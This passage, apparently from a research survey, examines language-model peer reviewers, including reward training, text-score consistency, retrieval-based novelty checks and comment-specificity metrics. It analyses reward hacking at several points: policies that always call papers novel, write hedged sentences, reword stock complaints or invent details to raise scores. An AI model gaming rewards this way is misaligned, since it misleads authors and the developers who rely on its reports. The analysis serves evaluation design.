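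They also tried rewarding only the reasons, and the judge then produced verdicts that contradicted its reasoning. The text and the verdict can therefore be inconsistent if developers reward only one of them.

The effect on a reviewer could be weaker, because a ten-point rating is harder to guess than a choice between two answers. ReviewRL's text scores barely changed when Zeng and colleagues left out the judge reward, though that run was very short.

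### Human text is a loose guide too

An automated reviewer trained on human reviews learns from text that doesn't closely determine whether a paper is accepted. Wen (2026), in *Decoupling Scores and Text*, collected about 30,000 ICLR submissions from 2021 to 2025 and tried to predict whether each 2025 paper was accepted. The best model using only ratings was right 91% of the time, and a simple rule that accepts papers with an average rating above 5.8 was right 90.7% of the time. The best model using only review text was right 81% of the time, compared with about 68% for always guessing "reject".

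The ten-point gap compares different kinds of model. The 91% comes from a small neural network fitted to earlier ICLR decisions, and the 81% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had no such training and read only the weaknesses. The comparison is fairer when the same general-purpose models read both:

| Input | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 | Qwen-turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings only | 81% | 84% | 86% | 76% |
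| Whole initial review | 78% | 76% | 74% | 67% |
| Strengths and weaknesses | 74% | 78% | 78% | 78% |
| Weaknesses only | 72% | 81% | 72% | 73% |

Gemini did only 3 points better with ratings than with strengths and weaknesses, and Qwen-turbo did slightly better with strengths and weaknesses. The figures for these models are whole percentages, while those for models fitted to past decisions have two decimals. The whole percentages may be rounded, but if they come from a sample of 100 papers, each has a standard error of about 4 points. Among the fitted models, ratings did about 18 points better than text, and the best text model reached only 73%. Ratings are probably the better guide, but it is unclear by how much.

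Wen attributes the gap to politeness. Reviewers soften their criticism with praise, so reviews of rejected papers contain more positive than negative words, and a model that reads them misses the fatal objection. The evidence is a dictionary-based count of positive and negative words, which doesn't show whether one criticism outweighs five compliments. Some of the praise may also be there only because ICLR's form asks for strengths.

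If praise misleads the models, removing the strengths should help them. It helped Gemini, but the other three models did worse with weaknesses alone than with strengths and weaknesses together. This counts against Wen's explanation but doesn't refute it, since some politeness may remain in the weaknesses.

There are other reasons to expect a gap. Area chairs see the ratings when they decide, so ratings predict decisions partly by influencing them. Reviewers can also raise a rating after the rebuttal without rewriting the weaknesses. Neither effect would mean that the original text contradicted the original rating.

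The topics a review covers are even less related to its rating. *Impact of large language models on peer review opinions* reports that, at ICLR, the correlation between mentioning a given aspect of a paper and the overall score was never stronger than 0.05. A reward like REMOR's, which counts kinds of comment, would therefore do little to tie a review's text to its rating.

### Giving a model the score in advance

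If a model's review text and score are connected, changing one should change the other. Preiss and Yang tested this in *Guiding LLM Peer Reviewers* (2026) by including a suggested score in the prompt. They used 98 health research papers that university specialists had scored from 1 to 4. The reviewers were Llama and Falcon models without special training, and the prompt attributed the suggested score to another model that had screened the paper.

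In the main experiment, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters reviewed each paper four times, once with each possible suggestion. Its final score matched the suggestion 32% of the time, which Preiss and Yang take as evidence that the model didn't simply copy. But a model unaffected by the suggestions would match exactly 25% of the time, so the result also shows that they had little influence. With other models and prompts, the score matched the suggestion more often, up to 48% of the time.

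Preiss and Yang then looked at what happened to the text when the suggestion was the specialists' own score. They compared cases where this corrected the model's original score with cases where the error remained:

- **Original score too low:** The balance of sentences about strengths over those about weaknesses rose by 12.5 percentage points in corrected reviews, but by only 2.2 points in uncorrected ones (both medians).
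- **Original score too high:** Corrected reviews described the work as novel or world-leading less often, while uncorrected reviews did so slightly more.

The tone of the review therefore tended to move with the score, but the reasons it gave did not reliably do so. When the model had scored a paper too low, its reviews covered more than three quarters of the specialists' points in the paper's favour. When it had scored a paper too high, they covered only 20 to 24% of the points against it, whether or not the suggestion had corrected the score. For points about methods, coverage was lower when the score had been corrected (10%) than when it had not (16%).

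These groups are small, language models labelled them, and most of the papers were good. Still, the results suggest that a model can give the same score as the specialists, in a suitable tone, without finding most of their reasons for a low score. A policy rewarded for its ratings could do the same by learning to sound disappointed when it gives a 3 and lukewarm when it gives a 5.

### Scores that bunch together

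Readers can also learn little about a review's text from its score when almost every paper gets the same score. In *Evaluating the Impact of Reviewer Guideline Design on LLM-Based Automated Peer Review*, Li, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) had three general-purpose models rate 1,500 ICLR 2024 papers, with and without reviewing guidelines. The scores bunched together when the models had no guidelines. Using the official NeurIPS guidelines spread the scores out and brought them closer to the human averages.

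Without guidelines, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the model Li and colleagues plotted, probably rated most papers generously, near 8. They say that the bunched scores were at the dataset's mean, as a safe default, but their error figures don't fit this. The model's typical error was 3.06 points. If the human averages were distributed as in 2025 (mean 5.2, standard deviation 1.2), always answering with the mean would give an error of only 1.2, while always answering 8 would give 3.05.

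Explicit criteria were not enough to fix this. The NeurIPS guidelines reduced the error to 2.07, but the error went back up to 3.08 when Li and colleagues had ChatGPT rewrite the guidelines as short instructions.

To make the score follow from written judgements, they also had the model answer 20 yes-or-no questions about a paper's merits and faults, then used a formula to turn the answers into a rating. The errors relative to human ratings rose from between 3.1 and 3.7 points to between 3.9 and 4.6. A rating can therefore follow exactly from the stated reasons and still be further from the human one, so developers who want ratings that are both consistent with the review and close to human ratings need to check for each.

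Qwen3-30B-A3B, using guidelines that Gemini had derived from low-quality human reviews, gave a paper on deep learning for tabular data a score of 8, even though its review noted missing code, limited theoretical justification and inconsistent results. Li and colleagues think the score doesn't match the text well, but that is debatable because most of the review is praise. A clearer problem is that the review commends the paper's "detailed ablation studies" and later asks for more detailed ones.

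With the NeurIPS guidelines, the same model rated the paper 6 and gave reasons that fit the rating better, such as the lack of code, error bars and a limitations section. Li and colleagues call this feedback highly actionable. It would also apply to many other papers, so a review's text can match its score without being specific to the paper.

Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, found similar bunching of scores at ICLR 2026. Human reviewers gave clear rejections an average of 3.4 and clear acceptances 6.8, while two general-purpose models that read only the text gave every group an average between 7.0 and 7.2. The models' criticisms may bunch as well. *PRISM* (2026), a benchmark for machine reviewers, reports that machine critiques hardly differ between accepted and rejected papers, whereas human critiques do differ.

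### Tests for a trained reviewer

Three kinds of test could show whether a reward-trained reviewer's text and ratings belong together.

One test is to remove the rating from each review and have a person or a model guess it from the text. If the guesses are much worse than for human reviews, the text no longer reflects the rating. Wen's experiment was a similar test on human reviews, with decisions in place of ratings. Accurate guesses would not be conclusive, because a policy could pass by using one stock phrase for each rating.

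Sun, Bai and colleagues apply a stricter test to judge models by measuring whether the explanation is enough to establish the verdict. Suppose a judge prefers answer A, and accuracy and clarity count equally. Each is scored from −1 (B is far better) to 1 (A is far better). The verified claims in the judge's explanation place accuracy between 0.4 and 0.8 but leave clarity anywhere from −1 to 1. In the worst case, the total is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × (−1) = −0.3, so the explanation doesn't establish that A is better. By a similar standard, "the experiments could be more extensive" would not establish a rating of 5, because it is compatible with almost any rating.

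If the policy writes its rating last, a tester can replace the review text with a harsher or kinder review of the same paper and let the policy continue. If the rating stays the same, the policy is basing it on something other than the text. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) reports the closest experiment, which used common-sense questions. General-purpose models rated an answer as more plausible when arguments for it were added, and less plausible when arguments against it were added. Those models did use the text, but nobody had trained them to hit a target rating.

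**Remove a flaw.** Suppose the authors of the compression paper add a run at 8 billion parameters, and the loss in accuracy stays small. The policy reviews both versions:

| Complaint about model size | Rating | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Disappears | Rises | Text and rating both follow the paper |
| Disappears | Stays the same | The flaw counted for little, or the rating doesn't depend on the text |
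| Stays | Rises | The rating reflects something the text leaves out |
| Stays | Stays the same | The reviewer didn't notice the change |

In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, Dycke and Gurevych (2025) ran the reverse of this test, adding flaws to sound papers. They had a language model break the link between results and claims in 133 accepted papers, for example by adding a conclusion that no experiment supported. They measured each review's score, how positive it was, and how much it discussed soundness. As a control, they made harmless changes, such as switching between American and British spelling.

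None of the twelve automatic reviewers, including the fine-tuned DeepReviewer and Reviewer2, reacted significantly more to the flaws than to the harmless changes on any of the three measures. To check that the test could detect a reaction, Dycke and Gurevych built artificial reviews that mentioned the flaw and lowered the score, and these differed significantly on all three. The automatic reviewers' text and scores stayed consistent only because neither responded, which matches the failure in the last row of the table.

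Alharbi also inserted 145 errors into papers. The reviews identified 12% of them, or 22% with a prompt to cross-check, but Alharbi didn't measure whether the errors lowered the scores.

This test needs several reviews of each version of a paper, because a complaint could easily disappear by chance. DeepReviewer's reviews changed so much after harmless edits to a paper that only about 27% of the combined points appeared in both the original and new reviews.

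None of these experiments used a reviewer trained with rewards. Running them on ReviewRL with and without the judge reward would show whether training with a judge that reads the review text also makes the rating depend on that text.

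## Checking novelty against retrieved papers

The generic review of the invented compression paper complained that "the novelty is limited", which a reviewer could write without opening the paper. A specific version would name an earlier paper (also invented here) and state the overlap:

> The method merges similar layers and then retrains the model briefly. Smith and Lee (2023) already do both, in the same order. The only new step is the rule for choosing which layers to merge, and no experiment isolates its effect.

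To write this comment, a model has to know about Smith and Lee's paper, which may be newer than the model's training data. A model that relies on memory may also misdescribe an earlier paper or invent one, so several developers have added a literature search.

### Searching before writing the review

To build the training data for DeepReview's novelty stage, Zhu and colleagues had a large Qwen model write three questions about each submission, covering its research gap, direction and methodological advance. A smaller Qwen model turned the questions into keywords, and Semantic Scholar, a search engine for academic papers, returned about 60 papers. A ranking model kept the ten most relevant. A model from OpenScholar, a system that answers scientific questions from published papers, then wrote a report on the submission's novelty.

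In the training data, these reports also drew on works that each paper's human reviewers had cited. A new submission has no such reviews yet, so the reports DeepReviewer uses in practice may be worse than those it was trained on. Switching from Fast mode to Best mode, the only mode that includes a search, raised the rank correlation with human ratings from 0.326 to 0.355, but Best mode also adds other stages, which may explain the rise.

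ReviewRL also starts by having Qwen3-8B write three questions about the paper's novelty, methods and relation to earlier work. A software agent passes each question to ArXiv-MCP, a tool that lets language models search arXiv and read papers there. The policy's input includes the answers, the details of the papers found and ranked excerpts from those papers.

Zeng and colleagues first had three language models compare each answer with one written without the search tool. The search-based answers won 95.0% of comparisons on factual accuracy, 83.3% on quality of evidence and 67.4% on clarity. These win rates are for answers to questions, not for reviews. They are unsurprising, because a model without a search tool has to answer questions about recent papers from memory.

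Zeng and colleagues then removed the retrieved text from the trained policy's input and had Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct score the reviews on the same seven qualities.

| Quality | With retrieval | Without retrieval | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic coverage | 4.36 | 4.12 | 0.24 |
| Similarity to a plausible human review | 4.16 | 4.07 | 0.09 |
| Correctness of claims | 4.52 | 4.35 | 0.17 |
| Absence of invented content | 4.62 | 4.35 | 0.27 |
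| Analytical depth | 4.18 | 4.04 | 0.14 |
| Actionable insights | 4.12 | 4.03 | 0.09 |
| Adherence to guidelines | 4.37 | 4.15 | 0.22 |

Every score fell without retrieval. Part of the drop may have come from the change in input rather than the loss of information, because the policy had always received search results in training. A policy trained without retrieval would make a fairer comparison.

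The scores are also weak evidence of whether the reviews described prior work correctly. Under the judge's criteria, a review's claims must be accurate about the paper under review, and any claim that this paper doesn't support counts as invented. Read strictly, the criteria would count even a true statement about Smith and Lee as invented. The training didn't check such statements either, because the judge model in ReviewRL's reward did not see the search results.

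### A system that assesses only novelty

Afzal, Nakov and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond "Not Novel Enough"*, built a system that assesses novelty and nothing else. They began with 200 ICLR 2025 submissions whose reviews often used words such as "novel" and "incremental", and kept the 182 whose reviews really assessed novelty. They noticed that reviewers check the authors' account of earlier work instead of accepting it, and that they separate new concepts from improvements in implementation. They wrote these habits into instructions for GPT-4.1, which they did not train further. The system works in three stages:

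1. **Extraction:** Software extracts the submission's title, abstract, reference list and every sentence that cites earlier work.
2. **Retrieval:** The system looks up the cited papers and runs five keyword searches for others, leaving out anything published after the submission. It ranks the results by similarity to the submission, has a language model rerank them, and keeps 20.
3. **Comparison:** GPT-4.1 lists the methods, problems, datasets, results, evaluations and novelty claims in each retrieved paper's title, abstract and introduction, and organises them into an overview of the field. It then compares each contribution the authors claim with the closest earlier work, and writes a paragraph of assessment.

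One of the 182 submissions proposes a way to reduce the memory that a language model needs for long texts. A human reviewer wrote that one component closely resembles two earlier methods, H2O and SnapKV. The system also called the submission incremental, but the methods it named included RazorAttention and PyramidKV. For comparison, Afzal and colleagues ran the novelty checker from Scideator, a tool for generating research ideas. The checker also mentioned RazorAttention, but concluded that the submission was novel. Two systems can cite the same earlier paper and reach opposite verdicts, so a novelty check has to assess how much a submission has in common with the earlier papers, as well as name them.

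To evaluate the system, Afzal and colleagues had GPT-4.1 list the main judgements in each human assessment of novelty. GPT-4.1 then checked whether the system made the same judgements and reached the same conclusion.

| Source of the assessment | Alignment with human reasoning | Agreement on conclusion | More favourable than the human | Less favourable than the human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scideator | 23.7% | 22.4% | 0.0% | 20.5% |
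| OpenReviewer | 42.4% | 46.8% | 6.3% | 15.3% |
| DeepReviewer | 50.6% | 51.5% | 21.7% | 9.1% |
| Another human reviewer | 65.1% | 62.8% | 6.7% | 15.0% |
| Afzal and colleagues' system | 86.5% | 75.3% | 16.3% | 3.0% |

DeepReviewer's result is striking because its training data included all 182 submissions. The system's lead over human reviewers is less impressive than it looks because, as Afzal and colleagues point out, a system that goes through every aspect of a paper will match part of what each reviewer said. Human reviewers reached different conclusions about novelty on 45 papers, and on 34 of those they had considered different aspects of the work.

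A reviewer with no knowledge of the literature could also do well on conclusions. Of the 352 reviews in the dataset, 234 were negative about novelty, so a reviewer that called every submission incremental would agree with about 66% of the reviews, assuming the judge sorted conclusions the same way. That is higher than the second human reviewer's rate and only nine points below the system's.

GPT-4.1 also wrote the system's assessments, rewrote the human ones in a matching style and judged the results, so any bias toward its own reasoning would raise the scores. Afzal and colleagues tested their instructions on the same papers they had studied to write them, which matters because the instructions accounted for most of the gain. Alignment rose from 39.3% with a naive prompt to 80.0% with the new instructions, and agreement rose from 24.7% to 71.5%. The instructions tell the model to check whether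 improvements come from "implementation details rather than conceptual advances", so some of the gain may come from a more sceptical default rather than better comparisons.

Three PhD students compared assessments in pairs, with more modest results. The system won 74% of comparisons with OpenReviewer, but only 39% with DeepReviewer and 36% with human reviewers, and many comparisons with the latter two were ties.

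Afzal and colleagues also checked 50 of the system's factual claims by hand and found 34 accurate, 14 partly accurate and 2 wrong. The partly accurate claims typically gave a wrong author or year. Afzal and colleagues consider these errors minor, but a submission's authors need the right name to find the earlier paper and respond to it.

Most of the comparisons rely on papers the submission already cites. When Afzal and colleagues used keyword searches alone, the ten highest-ranked papers had only a 32% overlap with those from the full search. The system is therefore better suited to catching authors who exaggerate their advance over the work they cite than to finding papers they missed. Finding a missed paper is often more valuable, because the authors can't have discussed it.

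### Later tests of novelty assessment

Giving a model search results doesn't necessarily improve what it writes about novelty. For *NovBench*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected 1,684 papers from EMNLP 2023, a computational linguistics conference. They gave 19 models the sentences from each introduction that describe what is new, asked for positive, neutral and negative comments, and compared these with the reviewers' comments on novelty.

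One of their measures, coverage, is the share of the reviewers' points that are similar to a point the model made. No model covered more than 27%. Without examples or search results in the prompt, the largest CycleReviewer covered 22% and DeepReviewer-14B covered 12%, although some fine-tuned reviewer models had trouble following the unfamiliar instructions. Adding retrieved papers lowered coverage for 14 of the 19 models.

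Retrieval also lowered the score for relevance in 17 of the 19. Wu, Zhao and colleagues suspect that the search results misled the models, but a model might also lose relevance for a good reason, such as discussing an earlier paper. The score measures how closely the comments match the authors' own account of what is new. Human reviewers scored only 2.79 on this five-point scale, compared with 3.70 for GPT-4o, because they don't use their comments to restate the introduction. The drop in coverage is better evidence that retrieval didn't help.

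The correctness measure is weaker still, since it compares only the proportions of positive, neutral and negative comments. A model that matches the human reviewers' proportions gets full marks for its comments, regardless of their content. The benchmark also consists mostly of accepted papers, which makes it a poor test of whether a model can recognise work that isn't new. Wu, Zhao and colleagues read the outputs of two of the stronger models and found formulaic text, exaggerated praise and forced criticisms.

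*NoveltyScope* (Tian and Liang, 2026) requires stricter evidence. The system picks out at most two of a submission's claimed contributions and searches a fixed collection of papers for earlier versions of each. To report that an earlier paper refutes a claim, it must quote a passage from each paper and explain the connection. Software then checks that the quotations appear in the source texts. If one doesn't, the system keeps the point only as a qualified remark.

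The system also treats a failed search as a lack of evidence, not as a sign of novelty. After the comparison, one model writes the case for a low novelty score, another writes the case for a high one, a third chooses a score from 1 to 5, and a fourth can request one revision. The case for a high score must name a specific technical difference from earlier work.

A criticism of a paper's novelty can be weak even when it quotes earlier work accurately. In a report on HiCLIP, a model that matches images with text, the system found a passage in an earlier paper, *Tree Transformer*, that describes a similar mechanism for processing language. HiCLIP also applies the idea to images and combines the two. Tian and Liang acknowledge that an overlap in one component does not disprove the novelty of the whole contribution.

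The numerical scores are not yet useful. Tian and Liang tested the system on 50 papers, ten at each of five levels of novelty. The best configuration was off by 1.16 points on average. Always answering 3 would give errors of 2, 1, 0, 1 and 2, for an average of 1.20. The other three configurations that used language models did worse than always answering 3, with errors between 1.22 and 1.48. The search also had no date filter, so a later paper could have counted against an earlier one. The paired quotations may be more valuable than the scores, because a reviewer can read them and decide.

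### Claims that are easy to verify

The *PRISM* benchmark (May 2026) scores novelty comments by how well earlier papers support them. A language model extracts every claim about novelty from a review, and a search collects up to 30 related papers. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite compares each claim with these papers, of which it sees only the titles and abstracts. Each comparison earns between −2, for a claim that the evidence contradicts or fails to support, and 2, for one that it fully supports. The score for a claim is a weighted average over the three most relevant papers, and the score for a review is

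> Novelty score = (average over claims + 2) ÷ 4

On 600 papers from three machine learning conferences, human reviews scored 0.802. Among the five automated systems, SEA, a fine-tuned reviewer that reads only the submission, scored highest at 0.854, and DeepReviewer, the only one that ran with a literature search, scored lowest at 0.769.

*PRISM* attributes the high scores partly to a preference for claims that are easy to verify. SEA made about three novelty claims per review, and 83% of them called the work novel. The share was 41% for DeepReviewer, which made between seven and eight novelty claims per review, and 62% for human reviewers.

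Praise is easier to verify because a claim that something is new passes when the search finds nothing similar, while a claim that it isn't new passes only when the search finds a particular earlier paper. If the compression method repeats Smith and Lee's but the search returns three other papers on compression, "The method is novel" would get full marks and the correct comment about Smith and Lee could get none. In the benchmark, positive claims had markedly stronger support than negative or unclear ones, whether humans or machines had written them.

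The judge does not follow this logic consistently. In one worked example, the search returned an irrelevant paper on image translation, and the judge gave −2 both to a claim that the work was novel and to a claim that it was not. On 25 papers that experts scored again, the judge's agreement with them on novelty was only fair (a kappa of 0.332, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

The highest-scoring claim in the same example was that the method was novel but that earlier work had introduced similar ideas. It received the maximum score against all three retrieved papers, while the two firmer claims averaged 0.67. *PRISM* presents this as a reward for careful calibration, but the claim names no earlier work, and a similar claim would be true of most papers.

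Other examples are mixed. A reviewer who objected that two datasets of the same kind already existed, and named them, got full marks. So did a complaint that a theoretical paper "lacks empirical validation", which isn't about novelty and would apply to many theoretical papers. A reviewer's suspicion that a paper's training data overlapped with its test data would, if correct, have mattered more than any remark about novelty, but it scored poorly because no retrieved paper could confirm it.

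### What happens if the score becomes a reward

*PRISM* is a benchmark, but a developer could easily use its novelty score to train a reviewer. Suppose the policy makes one claim per paper and earns 1 if the claim passes and 0 if it doesn't. Let p be the share of papers that are really new, and r the chance that the search finds the earlier paper when there is one. A perfect reviewer and a policy that always writes "novel" would earn, on average:

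> Perfect reviewer = p + (1 − p) × r
>
> Always "novel" = p + (1 − p) × (1 − r)

If 60% of papers are new and the search finds the earlier paper 30% of the time (r = 0.3), the perfect reviewer earns an average reward of 0.72, while a reviewer that always praises novelty earns 0.88. When r is 0.8, they earn 0.92 and 0.68. They earn the same when r is 0.5, whatever the share of new papers. Nobody has measured r for *PRISM*, and r must also reflect how often the judge recognises the overlap. A judge that reads only titles and abstracts will miss overlap in a methods section.

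A better search would not fix the problem with hedged sentences. If "novel, although similar ideas exist" passes the check whether or not the search finds anything, it earns a reward of 1 on every paper, more than the perfect reviewer gets. Training would then favour a sentence that fits almost any submission, as it can under REM-CTX's novelty reward.

A developer could instead follow Tian and Liang's rules, which give no reward for "novel" after a failed search and reward "not novel" only with a named paper and matching quotations. Constant praise and the hedged sentence would then receive no reward. But recognising new work would not be rewarded either, so the policy would have an incentive to find an overlap in every paper. Most methods share some component with an earlier one, as HiCLIP does, so a policy could learn to quote that component each time. Such criticisms would be specific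 and accurate, but many would be unfair. To prevent this, the reward would also have to depend on whether the overlap covers the contribution that the authors claim, which a quotation check does not test.

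## Measuring whether a single comment is specific, grounded and actionable

Matching quotations can tie a novelty claim to an earlier paper, but most criticisms in a review aren't about novelty. Researchers measure how specific these other criticisms are by either comparing each one with comments on other papers or grading it on a written scale.

### Comparing comments across papers

*LLMs Assist NLP Researchers* introduced a measure called ITF-IDF, which is high when a model's comments rarely recur. It adapts TF-IDF, a formula that search engines use to find words that are common in one document but rare in others. For a set of reviews of different papers,

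> ITF-IDF = average over reviews of [average over comments of log(n ÷ O) × log(m ÷ R)]

- **n** is the number of comments in the review.
- **O** is how often the comment occurs in that review.
- **m** is the number of reviews in the set, one per paper.
- **R** is how many of those reviews contain the comment.

O and R are soft counts. A small language model scores how similar two comments are in meaning, with 1 for identical comments. Each pair that scores at or above a threshold, usually 0.5, adds its score to the count, and other pairs add nothing. Each comment matches itself, so O and R are always at least 1.

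Suppose a model reviews 20 papers, including the invented compression paper, and makes ten comments on each. For the stock complaint below, 14 of the other reviews contain a similar comment, each with a similarity of 0.8 to the complaint, so R is 1 + 14 × 0.8 = 12.2.

| Comment | O | R | log(10 ÷ O) | log(20 ÷ R) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The experimental evaluation is limited" | 1 | 12.2 | 2.30 | 0.49 | 1.1 |
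| "The loss in accuracy grows from 1 point to 4 as the model gets larger" | 1 | 1 | 2.30 | 3.00 | 6.9 |

On 20 real papers, human reviews scored 6.04, Claude 3 Opus 4.09, Gemini 1.5 Flash 3.82 and GPT-4 Turbo 3.34. The order was the same at every threshold tested. At a threshold of 0.99, which catches only near-verbatim repeats, the gap was narrower, with humans at 9.50 and the models between 8.42 and 9.32, so the models were mostly rewording their stock comments. The comparison is a little unfair to the models because each wrote all 20 of its reviews, while the human reviews came from many people. One person reviewing 20 papers would probably repeat some comments too.

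The score also depends on how many comments a review contains. A review with a single comment scores 0, however precise the comment is, because log(1 ÷ 1) is 0. This makes a result in *TreeReview* (Chang, Li and colleagues, 2025) harder to interpret. The TreeReview system prompts a model to break a review into a tree of smaller questions, and its comments on 80 papers scored 4.62. A version of MARG without its refinement stage scored 5.37, the highest of the systems compared, but only 6% of its comments matched a point from the human reviewers, compared with 32% of TreeReview's.

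This version of MARG may have written more comments rather than sacrificed alignment with human reviewers for diversity, as Chang and colleagues conclude. The published precision and recall imply about 24 comments per paper for MARG and six for TreeReview, which would make the highest possible scores about 14 for MARG and 8 for TreeReview. TreeReview reached 57% of its maximum and MARG 39%.

ITF-IDF does not test whether a comment is true. A complaint about Lemma 3 in a paper with no lemmas would probably be unique, and would get the full score of 6.9. True comments about common faults score low, and a comment that would fit most papers gets the full score if the model writes it only once.

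### Grading each comment on a scale

The main scales come from the RevUtil dataset, presented in *The Good, the Bad and the Constructive* (Sadallah, Baumgärtner et al., 2025). Its creators split the weaknesses sections of reviews into single comments and had people grade 1,430 of them from 1 to 5 on four scales: actionability, grounding and specificity (combined), verifiability, and helpfulness. *Is Peer Review Really in Decline?* (Kuznetsov, Nayak et al., 2026) gives guidelines with examples for the first two scales.

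| Score | Actionability | Grounding and specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Explicit and concrete | Fully grounded and specific |
| 4 | Implicit but concrete | Fully grounded but under-specific |
| 3 | Explicit but vague | Weakly grounded but specific |
| 2 | Implicit and vague | Weakly grounded and not specific |
| 1 | No action | Not grounded |

An action that a comment asks for is explicit if the comment states it directly, and implicit if the authors have to infer it. The action is concrete if the authors would know how to carry it out. A comment is fully grounded if the authors can tell exactly which part of the paper it concerns, and weakly grounded if they can only make an educated guess. The comment is specific if it explains what is wrong with that part.

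Here are three versions of one comment on the compression paper, with the grades they would probably get:

| Comment | Actionability | Grounding and specificity |
|---|---|---|
| "The experimental evaluation is limited." | 2 | 2 |
| "Please extend the experiments in Section 5." | 3 | 4 |
| "The abstract promises a method for any model size, but Table 2 covers only 1 and 3 billion parameters. Please add a run at 8 billion." | 5 | 5 |

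The second version shows no more understanding of the paper than the first, but it scores two points higher on grounding because it gives a section number. The earlier request for results over five random seeds is generic, yet it would score 5 on both scales if it named Table 2. The scales measure how clearly a comment states a location, a fault and a remedy, but not whether the comment would also fit other papers.

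Verifiability applies only to comments that make a claim, and measures how well the reviewer supports that claim with reasoning, common knowledge or references. In an example that Şahinuç and colleagues give to their evaluator, a reviewer calls lines 102–106 misleading and briefly says why. The comment gives an exact location but gets only 3 for verifiability because it explains too little.

### How well people and models agree

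One researcher and the two best-performing annotators from a pool of 48 recruits graded each RevUtil comment. Sadallah and colleagues then fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 10,000 comments graded by GPT-4o. The table shows agreement as weighted kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), which counts large disagreements more than small ones.

| Scale | Between people | Fine-tuned Llama and people | GPT-4o and people |
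|---|---|---|---|
| Actionability | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| Grounding and specificity | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Verifiability | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Helpfulness | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.40 |

GPT-4o had no worked examples in this test. When it had examples and a separate prompt for each scale, it did about as well as the Llama model on comments where at least two of the three people agreed.

People agreed least about grounding, the scale most relevant to this subject. Sadallah and colleagues trace most of the serious disagreements to comments that refer to part of a paper without naming it, such as a complaint that the method is tested on only two datasets. Annotators disagree about whether the authors will know which part is meant. The first comment on the compression paper has the same problem, and a lenient annotator might give it a 4. Both models' grades for grounding agreed with people's grades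 more than people's grades agreed with each other, which is possible when a model's grades lie between those of annotators who disagree.

The models also made systematic errors. When GPT-4o's actionability grade was far from the human majority's, it was too low 90% of the time, typically because GPT-4o treated a reviewer's question as vague. A policy rewarded by such a judge would learn to give instructions even when it was unsure and a question would be more appropriate.

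The dataset doesn't include the papers under review, and the fine-tuned model doesn't take them as input. Sadallah and colleagues tried adding the full paper to GPT-4o's input for 100 comments, and agreement with the human grades fell on every scale except verifiability. They suspect that the extra text distracted the model. But the human grades were based on the comment alone, so agreement could also have fallen where GPT-4o used the paper to correctly detect a mistake in a comment.

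A model that recognises vague comments may still miss generic ones. *LLMs Assist NLP Researchers* tested whether three models could find the sentences that experts had marked as faulty in human reviews. The models caught between 59% and 86% of those marked as vague, where the reviewer called something missing without naming it, but only two or three of the 19 marked as superficial, meaning generic or unsupported. The difference is large, although 19 sentences is a small sample and current models may do better.

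### What the scales show about human reviews

Kuznetsov and colleagues used these scales to test the common belief that peer review is getting worse. They sampled about 1,000 reviews from each of 16 review rounds at ICLR (2018 to 2025), NeurIPS (2021 to 2025) and ACL Rolling Review (2022, 2024 and 2025). GPT-5.2 split each review into single points, and the fine-tuned Llama model graded the criticisms and questions for actionability and grounding. The other four measures were the review's length and the number of points, requests and explicit references to parts of the paper, such as "Table 1" or "line 100". The overall score is the unweighted average of all six measures after rescaling.

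The median score did not consistently decline at any of the three venues. At ICLR, the median for actionability rose by 0.3 to 0.7 points on the five-point scale between 2018 and 2025, while the change in grounding was not statistically significant. The rise might partly reflect changes to the review form, which was a single text box in 2018 and had a separate field for questions by 2024. Most of the NeurIPS reviews and all the ACL Rolling Review ones were of accepted papers, and some came from people who had agreed to their release, so reviews at those two venues may be worse on average than the sample suggests.

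Human comments scored well below the maximum on these scales, averaging 2.5 for actionability and 3.1 for grounding. The median review contained two explicit references to the paper. A policy could easily beat those averages, just as REMOR-U beat human reviewers on its own reward.

Kuznetsov and colleagues validated the overall score against human ratings of 100 reviews and found a correlation of 0.5 to 0.6, depending on whose ratings they used. The score clearly identifies extremes. The lowest-scoring review, from 2019, consisted only of "I will add it tomorrow", while the highest-scoring one ran to ten pages and led the paper's authors to offer the reviewer co-authorship. But none of the six measures tests whether a criticism is correct, so the scores would not have changed if reviewers had made more mistakes each year in equally clear sentences. Kuznetsov and colleagues acknowledge that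 quality may have declined in ways they did not measure.

### Automated feedback at ICLR 2025

Feedback on vague comments can prompt human reviewers to improve them. Thakkar and colleagues ran a randomised trial involving about 20,000 reviews at ICLR 2025. Language models read reviews and sent the reviewers suggestions, including ways to make vague comments clearer. Reviewers could ignore the suggestions, and 27% of those who received feedback revised their reviews. Sadallah and colleagues report that readers preferred the revised version in 89% of cases.

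If both figures apply to the same reviews, the feedback improved about a quarter of the reviews that received it. The 89% covers only reviewers who chose to revise, so it is not a randomised result. Length may also explain some of the preference, since Goldberg and colleagues found that evaluators favoured reviews padded with useless text. A reader can also prefer a clearer comment without checking whether it is true.

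Kuznetsov and colleagues found a small rise in their overall score at ICLR between 2024 and 2025. The trial is unlikely to explain much of it, because even if all 20,000 reviews received feedback and 27% of them were revised, that would be only about 12% of that year's reviews.

REVAS's *Write Reviews That Actually Help Authors* describes a tool that reviewers can use before they submit. It grades each paragraph of a draft's weaknesses section on four qualities, including actionability and grounding, and suggests how to improve it. A human reviewer who has read the paper can use such a suggestion to express something they already know, but a policy trained on the same grades may have nothing more to add and can raise its score by inventing details.

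### Raising the score without a better diagnosis

Sadallah and colleagues hope developers will use their data to train reward models for reviewers, and in 2026 some developers built rewards on such scales. Kuznetsov and colleagues warn that their measures can be gamed, and each measure has its own weakness.

A policy can raise its ITF-IDF score by rewording a stock complaint or adding the name of a component from the paper. If this lowers the complaint's similarity to the policy's other comments from 0.8 to 0.49, the matches no longer count, and the complaint's score rises from 1.1 to 6.9. Writing 40 distinct comments instead of 10 also raises the maximum score by 60%.

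**Counts of references.** Kuznetsov and colleagues find explicit references by matching patterns in the text, so "Table 9" counts as a reference even if the paper has only four tables.

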